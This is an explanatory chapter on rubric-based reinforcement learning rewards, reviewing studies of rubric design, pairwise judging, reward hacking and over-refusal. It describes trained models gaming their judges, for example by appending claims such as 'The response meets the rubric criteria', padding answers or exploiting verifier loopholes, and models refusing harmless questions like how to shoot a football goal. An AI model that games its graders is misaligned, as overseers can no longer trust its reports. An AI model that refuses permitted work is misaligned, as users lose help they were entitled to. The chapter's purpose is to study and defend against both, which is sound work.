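Answer A is a two-line note to a colleague. Answer B explains the calculation to a student in four paragraphs and ends with the same advice. They have almost no sentences in common, but both score 2.7 out of 3.0, so GRPO gives them the same advantage.

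Answer C recommends the full 780 mEq at once. It still scores 1.3 of 3.0, because credit for the arithmetic partly offsets the dangerous dose. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which describes how to write rubrics for training, lists partial credit for confidently wrong answers among the predictable failures. In a group with A and B, the update would discourage C. If the other answers only applied the formula, they would earn 0.33 each, less than C, and the update would reinforce C.

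Gunjal and colleagues also test having the judge read all the rubric's criteria with their labels and give the answer one grade from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can treat the wrong dose as disqualifying. If each criterion would otherwise need its own call, this method also reduces the calls per prompt from 120 (16 rollouts with 7.5 criteria each) to 16. However, a developer can no longer see which criterion lowered an answer's grade.

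RLVR is the special case of the formula in which a program checks a single criterion of weight 1, so the reward can only be 1 or 0. The four medical criteria allow ten different rewards, which makes ties within a group less likely, but each check now depends on a judge's reading of the text. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps some checks exact by using a program for the criteria that a program can verify, and lets the judge give half credit on the others.

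### What the rubrics added

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt and gpt-4o-mini as the judge. Their main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. After training on about 20,000 medical prompts, the model whose judge read a rubric and gave one grade outperformed the model trained with a plain grade by up to 31% in relative terms. A similar experiment in science gave a 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

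To find out where a rubric's value comes from, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, which already had physicians' rubrics, and held out another 1,000 for testing. All the rubric results in this comparison use the single grade.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers (SFT) | 20.4% |
| Plain overall grade | 23.9% |
| Grade with a reference answer | 31.7% |
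| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference | 35.9% |

The best method beats the plain grade by 12 percentage points, and showing the judge a reference answer gains 7.8 of them. Much of the benefit therefore comes from telling the judge what a good answer contains, in whatever form. The weakest rubrics beat the reference method by only 0.3 points, which is too small a gap to support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that even these significantly surpass it. The rubrics written from references have a clearer lead of about four points. They also did at least as well as the physicians' rubrics, which suggests that an expert can write one good answer and leave the list of criteria to a model.

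These scores probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, so a policy trained on rubrics has been trained for that kind of test. In the main experiments, gpt-4o-mini also graded both the training rollouts and the final test. The multiple-choice test has neither problem, and the gain there was much smaller.

The rubric's breadth mattered more than its details. In a further comparison, policies trained only on the Essential criteria scored 34.9% and those trained on full rubrics 37.2%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, perhaps because it is hard for one model to predict another's mistakes. Removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%. Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. Across four judges, scores ranged from 25.0% to 27.9% with a rubric and from 22.0% to 25.4% without one, and the smallest judge gained the most.

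Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic rubric for every prompt, which gave equal weight to whether the answer was correct, complete, concise and useful. It did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics because it omits what each question requires and the common mistakes on it. To apply "contains correct information", the judge has to detect without help from the rubric that 780 mEq is the wrong first dose. Four equal criteria also allow only five different rewards, and a fluent answer to almost any question can appear to meet all four. In many groups, the answers will then get the same reward or differ only because of the judge's errors.

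### Comparing answers with each other

A judge can read two answers and choose the better one instead of giving each an absolute score. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts find this easier. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality for 30 commercial law tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Fifty-one lawyers then scored answers against an expert rubric on some tasks and compared them in pairs on others.

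The lawyers' pooled comparisons ranked the three levels much more accurately than their rubric scores did, with average rank correlations of 0.908 and 0.150. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for a rubric score. But dozens of lawyers can't judge every rollout in reinforcement learning, so the figures for single judgments are more relevant, and there the gap was smaller. One comparison favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time, and a pair of rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. Language models acting as judges showed the same pattern.

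Part of this advantage may come from a preference for long answers. The better answers were usually longer, and when Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths, they estimated that length accounted for about two thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, adds that the prompts made every aspect of an answer better or worse together. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to catch those differences. The experiment is therefore better evidence about judging overall quality than about finding omissions.

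### Criteria written for each pair

*Open Rubric System* keeps the comparison but makes its reasons explicit. The judge first lists the main differences between two answers, then writes weighted criteria that address them. These criteria follow a general guide, called a meta-rubric, that sets out the principles to apply and the failures never to excuse. For each criterion, the judge scores one answer against the other from −2 (clearly worse) to +2 (clearly better), and the software takes the weighted average of these scores.

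Suppose the first of two replies about a medicine gives much fuller warnings (+2 for the first reply) and the second has a slightly kinder tone (−1 for the first reply). If the judge weights warnings at 3 and tone at 1, the first reply scores (3 × 2 + 1 × (−1)) / 4 = 1.25. Programs check countable requirements, such as a word limit, and add a fixed amount to the score or subtract it.

Comparing every pair among eight rollouts takes 28 judgments. Jia and colleagues instead pick one rollout at random and compare the other seven with it.

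They first measured how often the method agrees with known preferences between answers. On one such test, RewardBench v2, it was right 90.7% of the time when the judge saw both answers before choosing its criteria. Accuracy fell to 86.2% when the judge wrote its criteria from the question alone, and to 86.1% when it scored answers one at a time.

They then trained a policy with 235 billion parameters three times, changing only the source of the reward. The average over five benchmarks was 68.4 with a preference reward model, 69.4 with the same rubric principles applied to single answers, and 71.3 with pairwise criteria. Nearly three quarters of the gain from pairwise criteria over the reward model came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, the policy trained with the reward model scored a point higher. Because they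 used only one policy model, it is hard to know how far the result generalizes. The judge ran on 128 processors with 80 GB of memory each, and scoring took 45% of each training step's time.

### Adding criteria one at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model to compare the policy's answers on one criterion at a time. It needs no reference answers, human preferences or stronger judge. An answer's reward under each criterion is the share of the other answers that it beats, so an answer that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 5/7.

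Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion has half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so when five are active, each of the earlier four has a weight of 1/8. For short stories there are 13 criteria, starting with whether the story follows the prompt and ending with originality. Changing the criteria and their weights is meant to stop the policy from exploiting any one criterion for long.

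A model can improve by its own judgment if it recognizes good answers more reliably than it writes them. Motwani and colleagues express this as the expected gain in quality from letting the judge choose between two sampled answers:

gap = μ · ν

Here μ is the average difference in quality between two answers, and ν is how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%, with larger differences counting for more. If answers differ by 0.2 on average and the judge picks the better one 75% of the time, whatever the size of the difference, the gap is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. They prove that a small update under idealized conditions improves average quality in proportion to this gap. The gap is zero if the judge can only guess or if all the answers are equally good. A policy that has collapsed onto one kind of answer therefore improves little, even with an excellent judge.

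They use separate criteria because an overall verdict gives less information about each one. When two answers are closely matched, one overall verdict based on K equally weighted criteria carries about 1/K² as much information about any one criterion as a verdict on that criterion alone. With 13 criteria, that is about 1/169.

They trained Qwen3-4B on 200 story prompts. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. No human compared the method with Rubrics as Rewards, but GPT-5.2 judged both against the starting model. The curriculum method won 73.9% of those comparisons and Rubrics as Rewards won 57.5%. Pairwise rewards without the curriculum reached 69.6%, while the curriculum without pairwise rewards reached 55.7%, so most of the gain in story writing came from comparing answers. Three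 random orders of the criteria did as well as the planned order or better, so the planned order did not matter.

On health questions, the full method raised the starting model's HealthBench score by 14.6%, and the curriculum with absolute scores raised it by 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that comparison adds less here than it does for the quality of a plot, because a judge's scores are already fairly reliable on questions such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects.

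This experiment also complicates the case against generic rubrics. Using the same 13 health criteria for every prompt worked slightly better than using prompt-specific rubrics, which gained 13.5%. On the part of HealthBench whose criteria several medical professionals had validated, the 13 criteria gained 25.4% and the prompt-specific rubrics 10.5%. But these 13 criteria are much more specific than "correct" and "useful". One is whether the answer invents laboratory values the user never gave, and another is whether it conveys urgency when a condition is serious. General criteria may work well if they name the failures typical of a field and are applied one at a time during training.

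The method requires 364 comparisons per prompt once all 13 criteria are active, because eight rollouts make 28 pairs. Absolute scores can tie, but a judge that must always name a winner will rank eight equally good answers by its own noise or bias. The judge in *Open Rubric System* can return a verdict of zero, which is the right result for two equally acceptable answers.

### Good answers that the author did not foresee

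A rubric gives full reward to answers that meet every criterion, so whoever writes it decides in advance which answers are fully acceptable. The bicarbonate rubric requires a recommendation of about 150 mEq. A doctor might reasonably propose a smaller first dose followed by another blood test, or want to know the cause of the acidosis before giving any. In the four-criterion version, either answer would lose a third of the reward. A rubric written from a reference answer rewards that answer's choices, including those that another expert would have made differently.

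Criteria can also miss what a person wanted. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* gives the example of someone who asks for help to "improve my Spanish". A rubric based on the literal request rewards lists of beginner's vocabulary, even if the rest of the conversation shows that the person already speaks Spanish. The paper's rubric writers therefore read several model answers and restate the person's aim in their own words before they write any criteria. Reading the answers first should also show them some good approaches they would not have thought of.

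Other qualities are hard to list at all. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognize persuasiveness and strategic judgment but can't break them down into checks, although their experiment can't show whether this or weaknesses in the particular rubrics explains the results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a result consistent with this suggestion. When judges rated answers without seeing the rubric, they rated the rubric-trained model higher than the same model before training on completeness, but lower on everything else, including overall quality.

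*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a theorem that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true measure of quality that has no correlation with the rubric's scores. That measure may not resemble anything people care about, so the theorem is a weak argument against a careful rubric for one kind of task. The survey's practical evidence is more worrying. In one study, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy on difficult pairs by 27% on average. In another, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%, which is worse than using no rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written without references still beat a plain grade, so the harm is not inevitable, but a rubric needs testing before anyone trains on it.

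A good rubric can stop being useful as the policy improves, because once most answers meet every criterion, it cannot separate a good answer from an excellent one. In *HarnessRL*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) respond by revising the criteria, the choice of prompts and the guidance given to the policy during training. They report gains of 2.8 to 3.1 points over the strongest alternatives on a mixture of medical, scientific, writing, role-play and instruction-following tasks. *RARE* (2026) describes several related methods that draw new criteria from recent answers. Unlike a fixed rubric, these methods can start rewarding an unfamiliar approach after the policy has tried it, but only if a model identifies the approach as good.

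Physicians wrote usable criteria for thousands of open-ended health conversations, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they argue that a rubric has no basis when a task has many valid outputs and no single correct one. The alternative they describe, counting an answer's errors instead of its merits, does suit tasks whose mistakes are easier to list than their good solutions. It allows for answers that nobody foresaw, but it also gives full marks to a refusal unless the list of errors includes failing to help.

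## How models exploit the scoring of open-ended answers

A judge makes mistakes even with a good rubric, and training can teach the model to exploit them. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. It requires no intent to cheat, because GRPO reinforces whatever the higher-scoring rollouts in a group have in common.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a judge's score into three parts:

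score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is reward for features that don't make the answer better, such as length, flattery or a particular layout. Because bias consistently favours these features, the policy can earn more reward by producing them more often. Noise is error that favours no kind of answer, so its effects largely average out over many groups. Under one definition, reward hacking occurs when average bias grows during training while average true quality stays level or falls.

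Suppose eight answers to a health question all have a true quality of 0.60. Two of them end by claiming to be accurate and complete, and the judge adds 0.20 for this. Those two score 0.80 and the other six 0.60, so their advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if two of eight answers to an arithmetic problem were correct. The update makes every token of the two self-praising answers more likely. Over many groups, however, it reinforces only the self-praise, because the medical content appears just as often in the answers that the update discourages.

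Self-praise can also outweigh a real improvement, as in this group:

| Answer | True quality | Bias | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary answers | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.54 each |
| One better answer | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | +0.90 |
| One ordinary answer with self-praise | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | +2.33 |

Training makes the better answer more likely, but it reinforces the self-praising one 2.6 times as strongly. Once every answer praises itself, all receive the same bonus, which cancels out when the advantages are computed. The model still keeps praising its answers because any answer that omits the praise now scores below the rest of its group.

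### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training, several biases act at once and nobody can observe true quality directly. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, an environment in which they plant one known bias at a time. One judge scores each answer against its rubric, and another checks only for the planted feature, which adds 0.5 to the reward. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. For each feature, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, separately on instruction-following tasks and on health questions from HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to hack the reward, and the total reward rose while the rubric score levelled off or fell.

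| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Hacking began later in runs with a lower ratio, probably because rewarding good answers also makes the features that happen to accompany them more common. Six runs are few, but the pattern also held in the runs the researchers repeated with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

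The damage varied with the planted bias. Training without one raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. With the bonuses for words and blessings, the model still improved slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2. A bonus of 0.5 is probably much larger than most natural biases, so these runs are better evidence of how hacking develops than of how often it occurs.

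### Self-praise that nobody planted

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-praise appeared in training with an ordinary judge, Qwen3-32B. In one example, a trained model had to derive a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a physical system. It described the derivation without providing it, claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." It received full marks, while a model trained by another method wrote out formulas and received 0.648.

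After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged claims of correctness in 75.2% of the first model's answers. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers under an instruction to give no credit for merely claiming to be correct, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

The habit probably began in supervised fine-tuning, where a larger model had written the examples after seeing the rubric and being told to maximize its score. Reinforcement learning then amplified the claims that the judge accepted. In the other method, the smaller model wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next token. After reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of this model's answers, and regrading hardly changed its score. Removing the instruction to maximize the score was not enough to prevent the problem. In a further run without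 that instruction, which also started from written examples, the model produced outlines that earned credit without the required content.

### Measuring the gap with a stronger judge

Developers can look for hacking by having a stronger judge grade the same answers as the training judge. The stronger judge should come from another model family, since related models may share biases. Strong judges cost too much to score every rollout, but developers can use one at intervals. Researchers often call the training judge's score the proxy score and the stronger judge's the gold score.

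In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 difficult HealthBench questions held out from training. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers to give a proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, graded them to give a gold score. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

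The direction of the curves is better evidence than the size of the gap. A fixed difference in leniency could put GPT-4o-mini's curve above Claude's, but it couldn't make one score fall while the other rises. However, the gold judge's errors may change as the policy's style changes, and this comparison can't rule that out.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reduces its reliance on any single judge by using a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These models agree with medical and scientific experts about as well as human experts agree with each other. The panel is therefore a useful reference, but experts often disagree, and all three models may make the same mistake, which the panel would then miss.

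The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B separately with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The starting figures include ordinary grading errors, so the rise is the clearer sign of hacking. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise on medical questions, which suggests that using a larger policy doesn't avoid the problem.

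Training with the weak judge led to lower-quality answers, as measured by HealthBench. The medical policy trained with that judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

### Misapplied rubrics and incomplete rubrics

In the cases that the panel rejected, the training judge had misapplied the rubric. It accepted part of a compound requirement, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related statement in place of the specific one required. Each mistake accounted for about a third of the cases. In the bicarbonate example, a judge might give full credit for "about 150 mEq over four hours" to an answer that states only the dose. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made all three kinds, in nearly the same proportions.

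A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric omits something that matters. To test for this, the researchers had the panel of three models compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against its starting model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. In the ratings without the rubric, the trained policy gained 1.07 points in completeness on a seven-point scale but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness.

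The weights in the rubrics suggest a reason. About 90% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on whether statements were true or whether the answer left out unwanted content. A policy can therefore gain credit by adding material and lose little if some of it is wrong. During training, the answers became longer and contained more false claims. This is a correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would help. The judges without a rubric may also have disliked long answers simply because they were long, though that would not easily explain the lower ratings for factual correctness.

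A safety score that a refusal can fully satisfy is incomplete in the opposite way, because it rewards absence alone.

### Hiding some criteria at each step

*Rubric Dropout* makes a rubric harder to exploit by changing which criteria count. At every training step, it ignores a new random selection of 30% or 50% of each prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three. All 16 rollouts for a prompt use the same selection, because scores based on different criteria would not be comparable. The judge still grades the whole rubric in a single call, so the method requires no extra judging.

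Suppose one answer scores 0.75 above its group's average on a single criterion, and another scores 0.25 above it on each of three. With equal weights, both lead by 0.75 in total. If the software ignores each criterion half the time, both leads average 0.375. But the first answer's lead is always either 0.75 or zero, while the second's takes one of those values only a quarter of the time and otherwise falls between them. An answer that depends on one criterion therefore gives a noisier training signal, which may slow the learning of tricks aimed at that criterion. The researchers present this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

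With half the criteria hidden, the 8B model's gold score, averaged over steps 400 to 600, was 30.1% on the medical test and 57.4% on the science test. With none hidden, the scores were 28.2% and 50.4%. The peak scores were similar, so hiding half the criteria mainly slowed the later decline. On science questions, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were hidden. Hiding 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than hiding none. Almost every setting had only one training run, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

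Dropout works less well when a rubric has overlapping criteria. One medical rubric, on an elbow injury common in small children, has four criteria about the underlying anatomy, including one that requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If each criterion is hidden half the time, two overlapping ones are hidden together only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides or keeps each group as a whole. It required only one extra round of sorting before training and raised gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across two subjects and three model sizes. Like ordinary dropout, though, it cannot add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

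### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) looks for criteria missing from a rubric before the policy can exploit the gaps. In one of its examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

In the RubricArmor method, an attacker model writes an answer meant to meet every criterion in the rubric but fail the task, and describes the answer's defect. The judge grades this answer. If it gets full marks, a separate quality judge without access to the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious. If so, a repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric needed to detect this defect and similar ones. The change is kept only if the answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds, but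 ends early after three consecutive rounds without a change.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers with a known preference. Counting ties as half, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a complete answer, so most of the benefit depends on having a complete answer to test. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer, averaging 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, up from 4.4.

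They then used each kind of rubric to train three small models on 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some margins were small. On a test of general writing and reasoning, for example, the 7B model scored 72.05 with RubricArmor and 71.62 with the next best method. These results show that the rubrics are useful for training, but the comparisons don't measure hacking directly.

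Preparing each rubric takes many model calls, but this happens only once, before training. The quality judge can also mistake an unusual but acceptable answer for a defective one, and the repaired rubric would then penalize it. The policy may still find exploits that the attacker never tried. For example, a new check on where Paris is located would not detect a false claim about its population.

### Detecting hacking during training

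Developers can use a gold judge to tell when to stop training, but a panel of three frontier models is expensive to run at every checkpoint. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a signal that requires no outside judge. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and calculate how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write as if the rubric were always in its prompt.

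With the weak judge, this difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, although the training reward kept rising. A developer could stop training at that point. However, the signal doesn't identify the exploit, and it can't be expected to reveal what the rubric omits, because it compares the policy with its own behaviour under the rubric.

Wang, Hao and colleagues had a language-model agent search the training logs instead. It could read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but was not told about the planted bias. The agent compared early answers with late ones, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut and narrowed down when the shortcut became common. On the six CHERRL runs with hacking, its estimates of that point were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Each run contained only one strong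 bias, and these six results don't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent does not change the reward, so someone still has to repair the judge or the rubric.

### The comparison with mathematics and code

Verifiers also have loopholes, but usually in a particular test. If the tests for a Fibonacci function use only the inputs 1 to 10, a program that stores ten numbers can pass without computing anything. A developer who notices this can fix it by adding more inputs. A judge's preference for confident language is harder to remove, because a stricter judge must still accept every good answer.

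Mathematics loses this advantage if a language model checks the answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy on problems with whole-number answers and used language models to judge whether each answer matched the key. Some judges accepted a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as correct. The untrained policy almost never wrote these answers, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts.

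They could then predict which loophole the policy would exploit first by multiplying how often it produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of answers and is accepted 30% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A pattern that is always accepted but makes up only 0.1% of answers earns about one every four steps. The policy exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first one it exploited had the highest product in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

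All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where honest attempts seldom succeed and an accepted trick receives about 2.6 times the advantage it would on easy ones. On these problems, a more accurate judge was not always safer. The policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted the empty patterns more often. Developers can predict this kind of exploitation before training starts, but only for loopholes they already know to look for.

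## How a reward for avoiding harm leads to over-refusal

Training can produce a bad policy even if the judge makes no mistakes. Refusing a harmful request does no harm, so a refusal correctly gets full marks from a judge that scores only harm. But a model trained only on harmful requests and only with this score can learn to refuse almost everything, including harmless questions, which researchers call over-refusal.

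### One reply for every harmful prompt

"I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" is an acceptable reply to every harmful request. No single answer is right for every mathematics problem. For example, a policy that always replied "77" would get the sum of the primes below 20 right and almost every other problem wrong.

Every prompt in the training set can therefore make refusals more likely. Careful answers about pickpocketing and petrol bombs share few words, but refusals to the two questions are nearly identical and probably reinforce each other. This adds to the drift towards common answers within a single prompt.

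A policy can also learn to refuse without learning which requests are harmful. When every training prompt is harmful, refusing everything earns the same reward as refusing only harmful requests. The two policies differ only on harmless prompts, which the training set doesn't contain, so the trained policy may refuse anything that resembles the training prompts.

A model can refuse a harmless request because it superficially resembles a harmful one. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, refused to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. They attributed such errors to lexical overfitting, in which a model links refusal to words like "kill" regardless of what the sentence means. They suspected that these words had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts during Llama 2's safety training, but couldn't check because Meta had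 not published details of the data.

Reasoning before answering doesn't necessarily prevent over-refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) says that the reasoning of current open models is often a "rubber stamp" for a response that is already determined.

### Training on harmful prompts alone

Kim and colleagues observed over-refusal in early runs of their safety training, which used only harmful prompts. If s is the highest harm score that their moderation program gives an answer in any category, the safety reward is

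r = 1 if s < 0.1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

The program reads only the final answer, not the reasoning. The threshold of 0.1 is meant to let the policy explore more freely.

Since 1 is the highest possible reward, a careful answer can at best tie with a refusal, an irrelevant remark or a blank.

In the harmful-only runs, the reward quickly levelled off and the responses became much shorter, whereas responses in mathematics usually get longer as a model improves. The trained model also refused harmless questions. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned briefly that instructions might help someone injure another player. To be cautious, it offered to talk about the game instead.

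Kim and colleagues explain that the model had learned the shortest style of reasoning it saw during supervised fine-tuning. The result was more extreme when some fine-tuning examples had empty reasoning traces. After reinforcement learning, the model gave a stock refusal to the football question, with no reasoning. A model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts reasoned at length about the same question and answered it.

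For the harmful-only runs, the paper reports training curves and sample answers, but not how often the models refused harmless prompts. Stronger evidence comes from later runs, in which 10% to 90% of the prompts were harmful. As that share rose, the models became safer but refused more harmless requests and reasoned less. All of these runs used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models.

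### How a small difference in score favours refusal

A careful answer to a risky question often has to mention the danger, so a moderation program may give it a slightly higher harm score than a refusal. We can derive the effect on training from the reward formula and the GRPO advantage, using invented scores.

Suppose a group of eight responses contains four refusals, each with a reward of 1.00, and four careful answers, each with a harm score of 0.15 and so a reward of 0.85. The mean is 0.925 and the standard deviation is 0.075. Each refusal gets an advantage of (1.00 − 0.925) / 0.075 = +1, and each careful answer gets −1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the push towards refusal as large as it would be if the careful answers had a reward of 0.

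The push against careful answers grows during training, as the following groups show. The harmful answer in the first group has a reward of 0.10.

| Group of eight | Each refusal | Each careful answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 refusals, 3 careful answers, 1 harmful answer | +0.59 | +0.07 | −2.57 |
| 4 refusals, 4 careful answers | +1.00 | −1.00 | none |
| 7 refusals, 1 careful answer | +0.38 | −2.65 | none |

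While the policy still gives harmful answers, careful ones score slightly better than average, and the update mildly favours them. Once the harmful answers are gone, the careful ones have the lowest scores in their groups. As they become rarer, the update penalises each one more heavily.

With the threshold, careful answers with harm scores below 0.1 earn the same reward as refusals. But the reward drops abruptly at 0.1. An answer with a harm score of 0.099 earns 1.00, while one at 0.101 earns about 0.90, so a small error by the moderation program can turn a tie into a strong preference for refusal. The KL penalty in Kim and colleagues' recipe has a coefficient of only 0.001, which is probably too small to counteract this.

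### Writing prompts that test for over-refusal

Ordinary questions rarely trigger refusals, so researchers test for over-refusal with harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest contains 250 of these, written by hand in ten categories. Some use a word in a safe sense, as in killing a Python process (a running program). Others ask about fiction, history or the meaning of a term. The test also includes 200 harmful prompts made by slightly editing safe ones, such as a prompt about killing a person. Without them, a model that complied with every request would get a perfect score.

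Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *OR-Bench*, producing 80,000 prompts. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful requests and rewrote each as five harmless ones. For example, a request about killing a person became one about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other models then voted on whether each new prompt was safe. A harder subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models refused.

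Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass this vote are harmful, which could be more than 1,400 of the 80,000. The share may be higher in the hard subset, because its prompts were chosen because models refused them, and models refuse harmful requests more often. Some apparent over-refusals on this subset may therefore be correct refusals.

For *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 500 prompts intended to get around safeguards on weapons, political violence and crime, along with a harmless counterpart for each. In one pair, about a 1950 robbery in Boston, the first prompt asks for a modern version in which the thieves disable today's security systems and escape, while the harmless one asks only for an account of what happened.

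In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had one language model write prompts that looked dangerous but were harmless, and another assess whether they were really unsafe. They kept a prompt only if at least one model from a separate pool refused it and a final check found it harmless. For the test set of about 1,100 prompts, human annotators then selected prompts that seemed sensitive but could be answered safely with enough context.

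The measured over-refusal rate depends heavily on how researchers choose prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the same models on several benchmarks, and the models refused an average of 6% of OR-Bench prompts, 12% of XSTest prompts and 40% of FalseReject prompts. Part of this difference is expected because FalseReject keeps only prompts that some model has already refused. An over-refusal rate therefore means little without the name of the benchmark, and none of these rates estimates how often models refuse people's requests in ordinary use. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reduces dependence on any one benchmark by using five sets of harmless prompts.

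### Detecting refusals and classifying partial answers

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This is practical for all 80,000 OR-Bench prompts, and in samples from two models its results differed from GPT-4's by only 1.2 and 2.4 percentage points. It still makes obvious mistakes. When someone asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 said it was sorry to hear about the hamster and then gave a helpful answer, which the search counted as a refusal.

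A judge can read the whole answer, but it has trouble classifying partial refusals. Röttger and colleagues sorted responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. A partial refusal might object to the idea of killing time at an airport and then suggest ways to pass the time. For Llama 2 with its original instructions, the researchers classified 21.6% of responses to safe prompts as partial refusals, while GPT-4 classified only 5.6% that way. They count a response that only offers an alternative as a full refusal. Under this rule, the football reply is a refusal, even though it offers to talk about the game.

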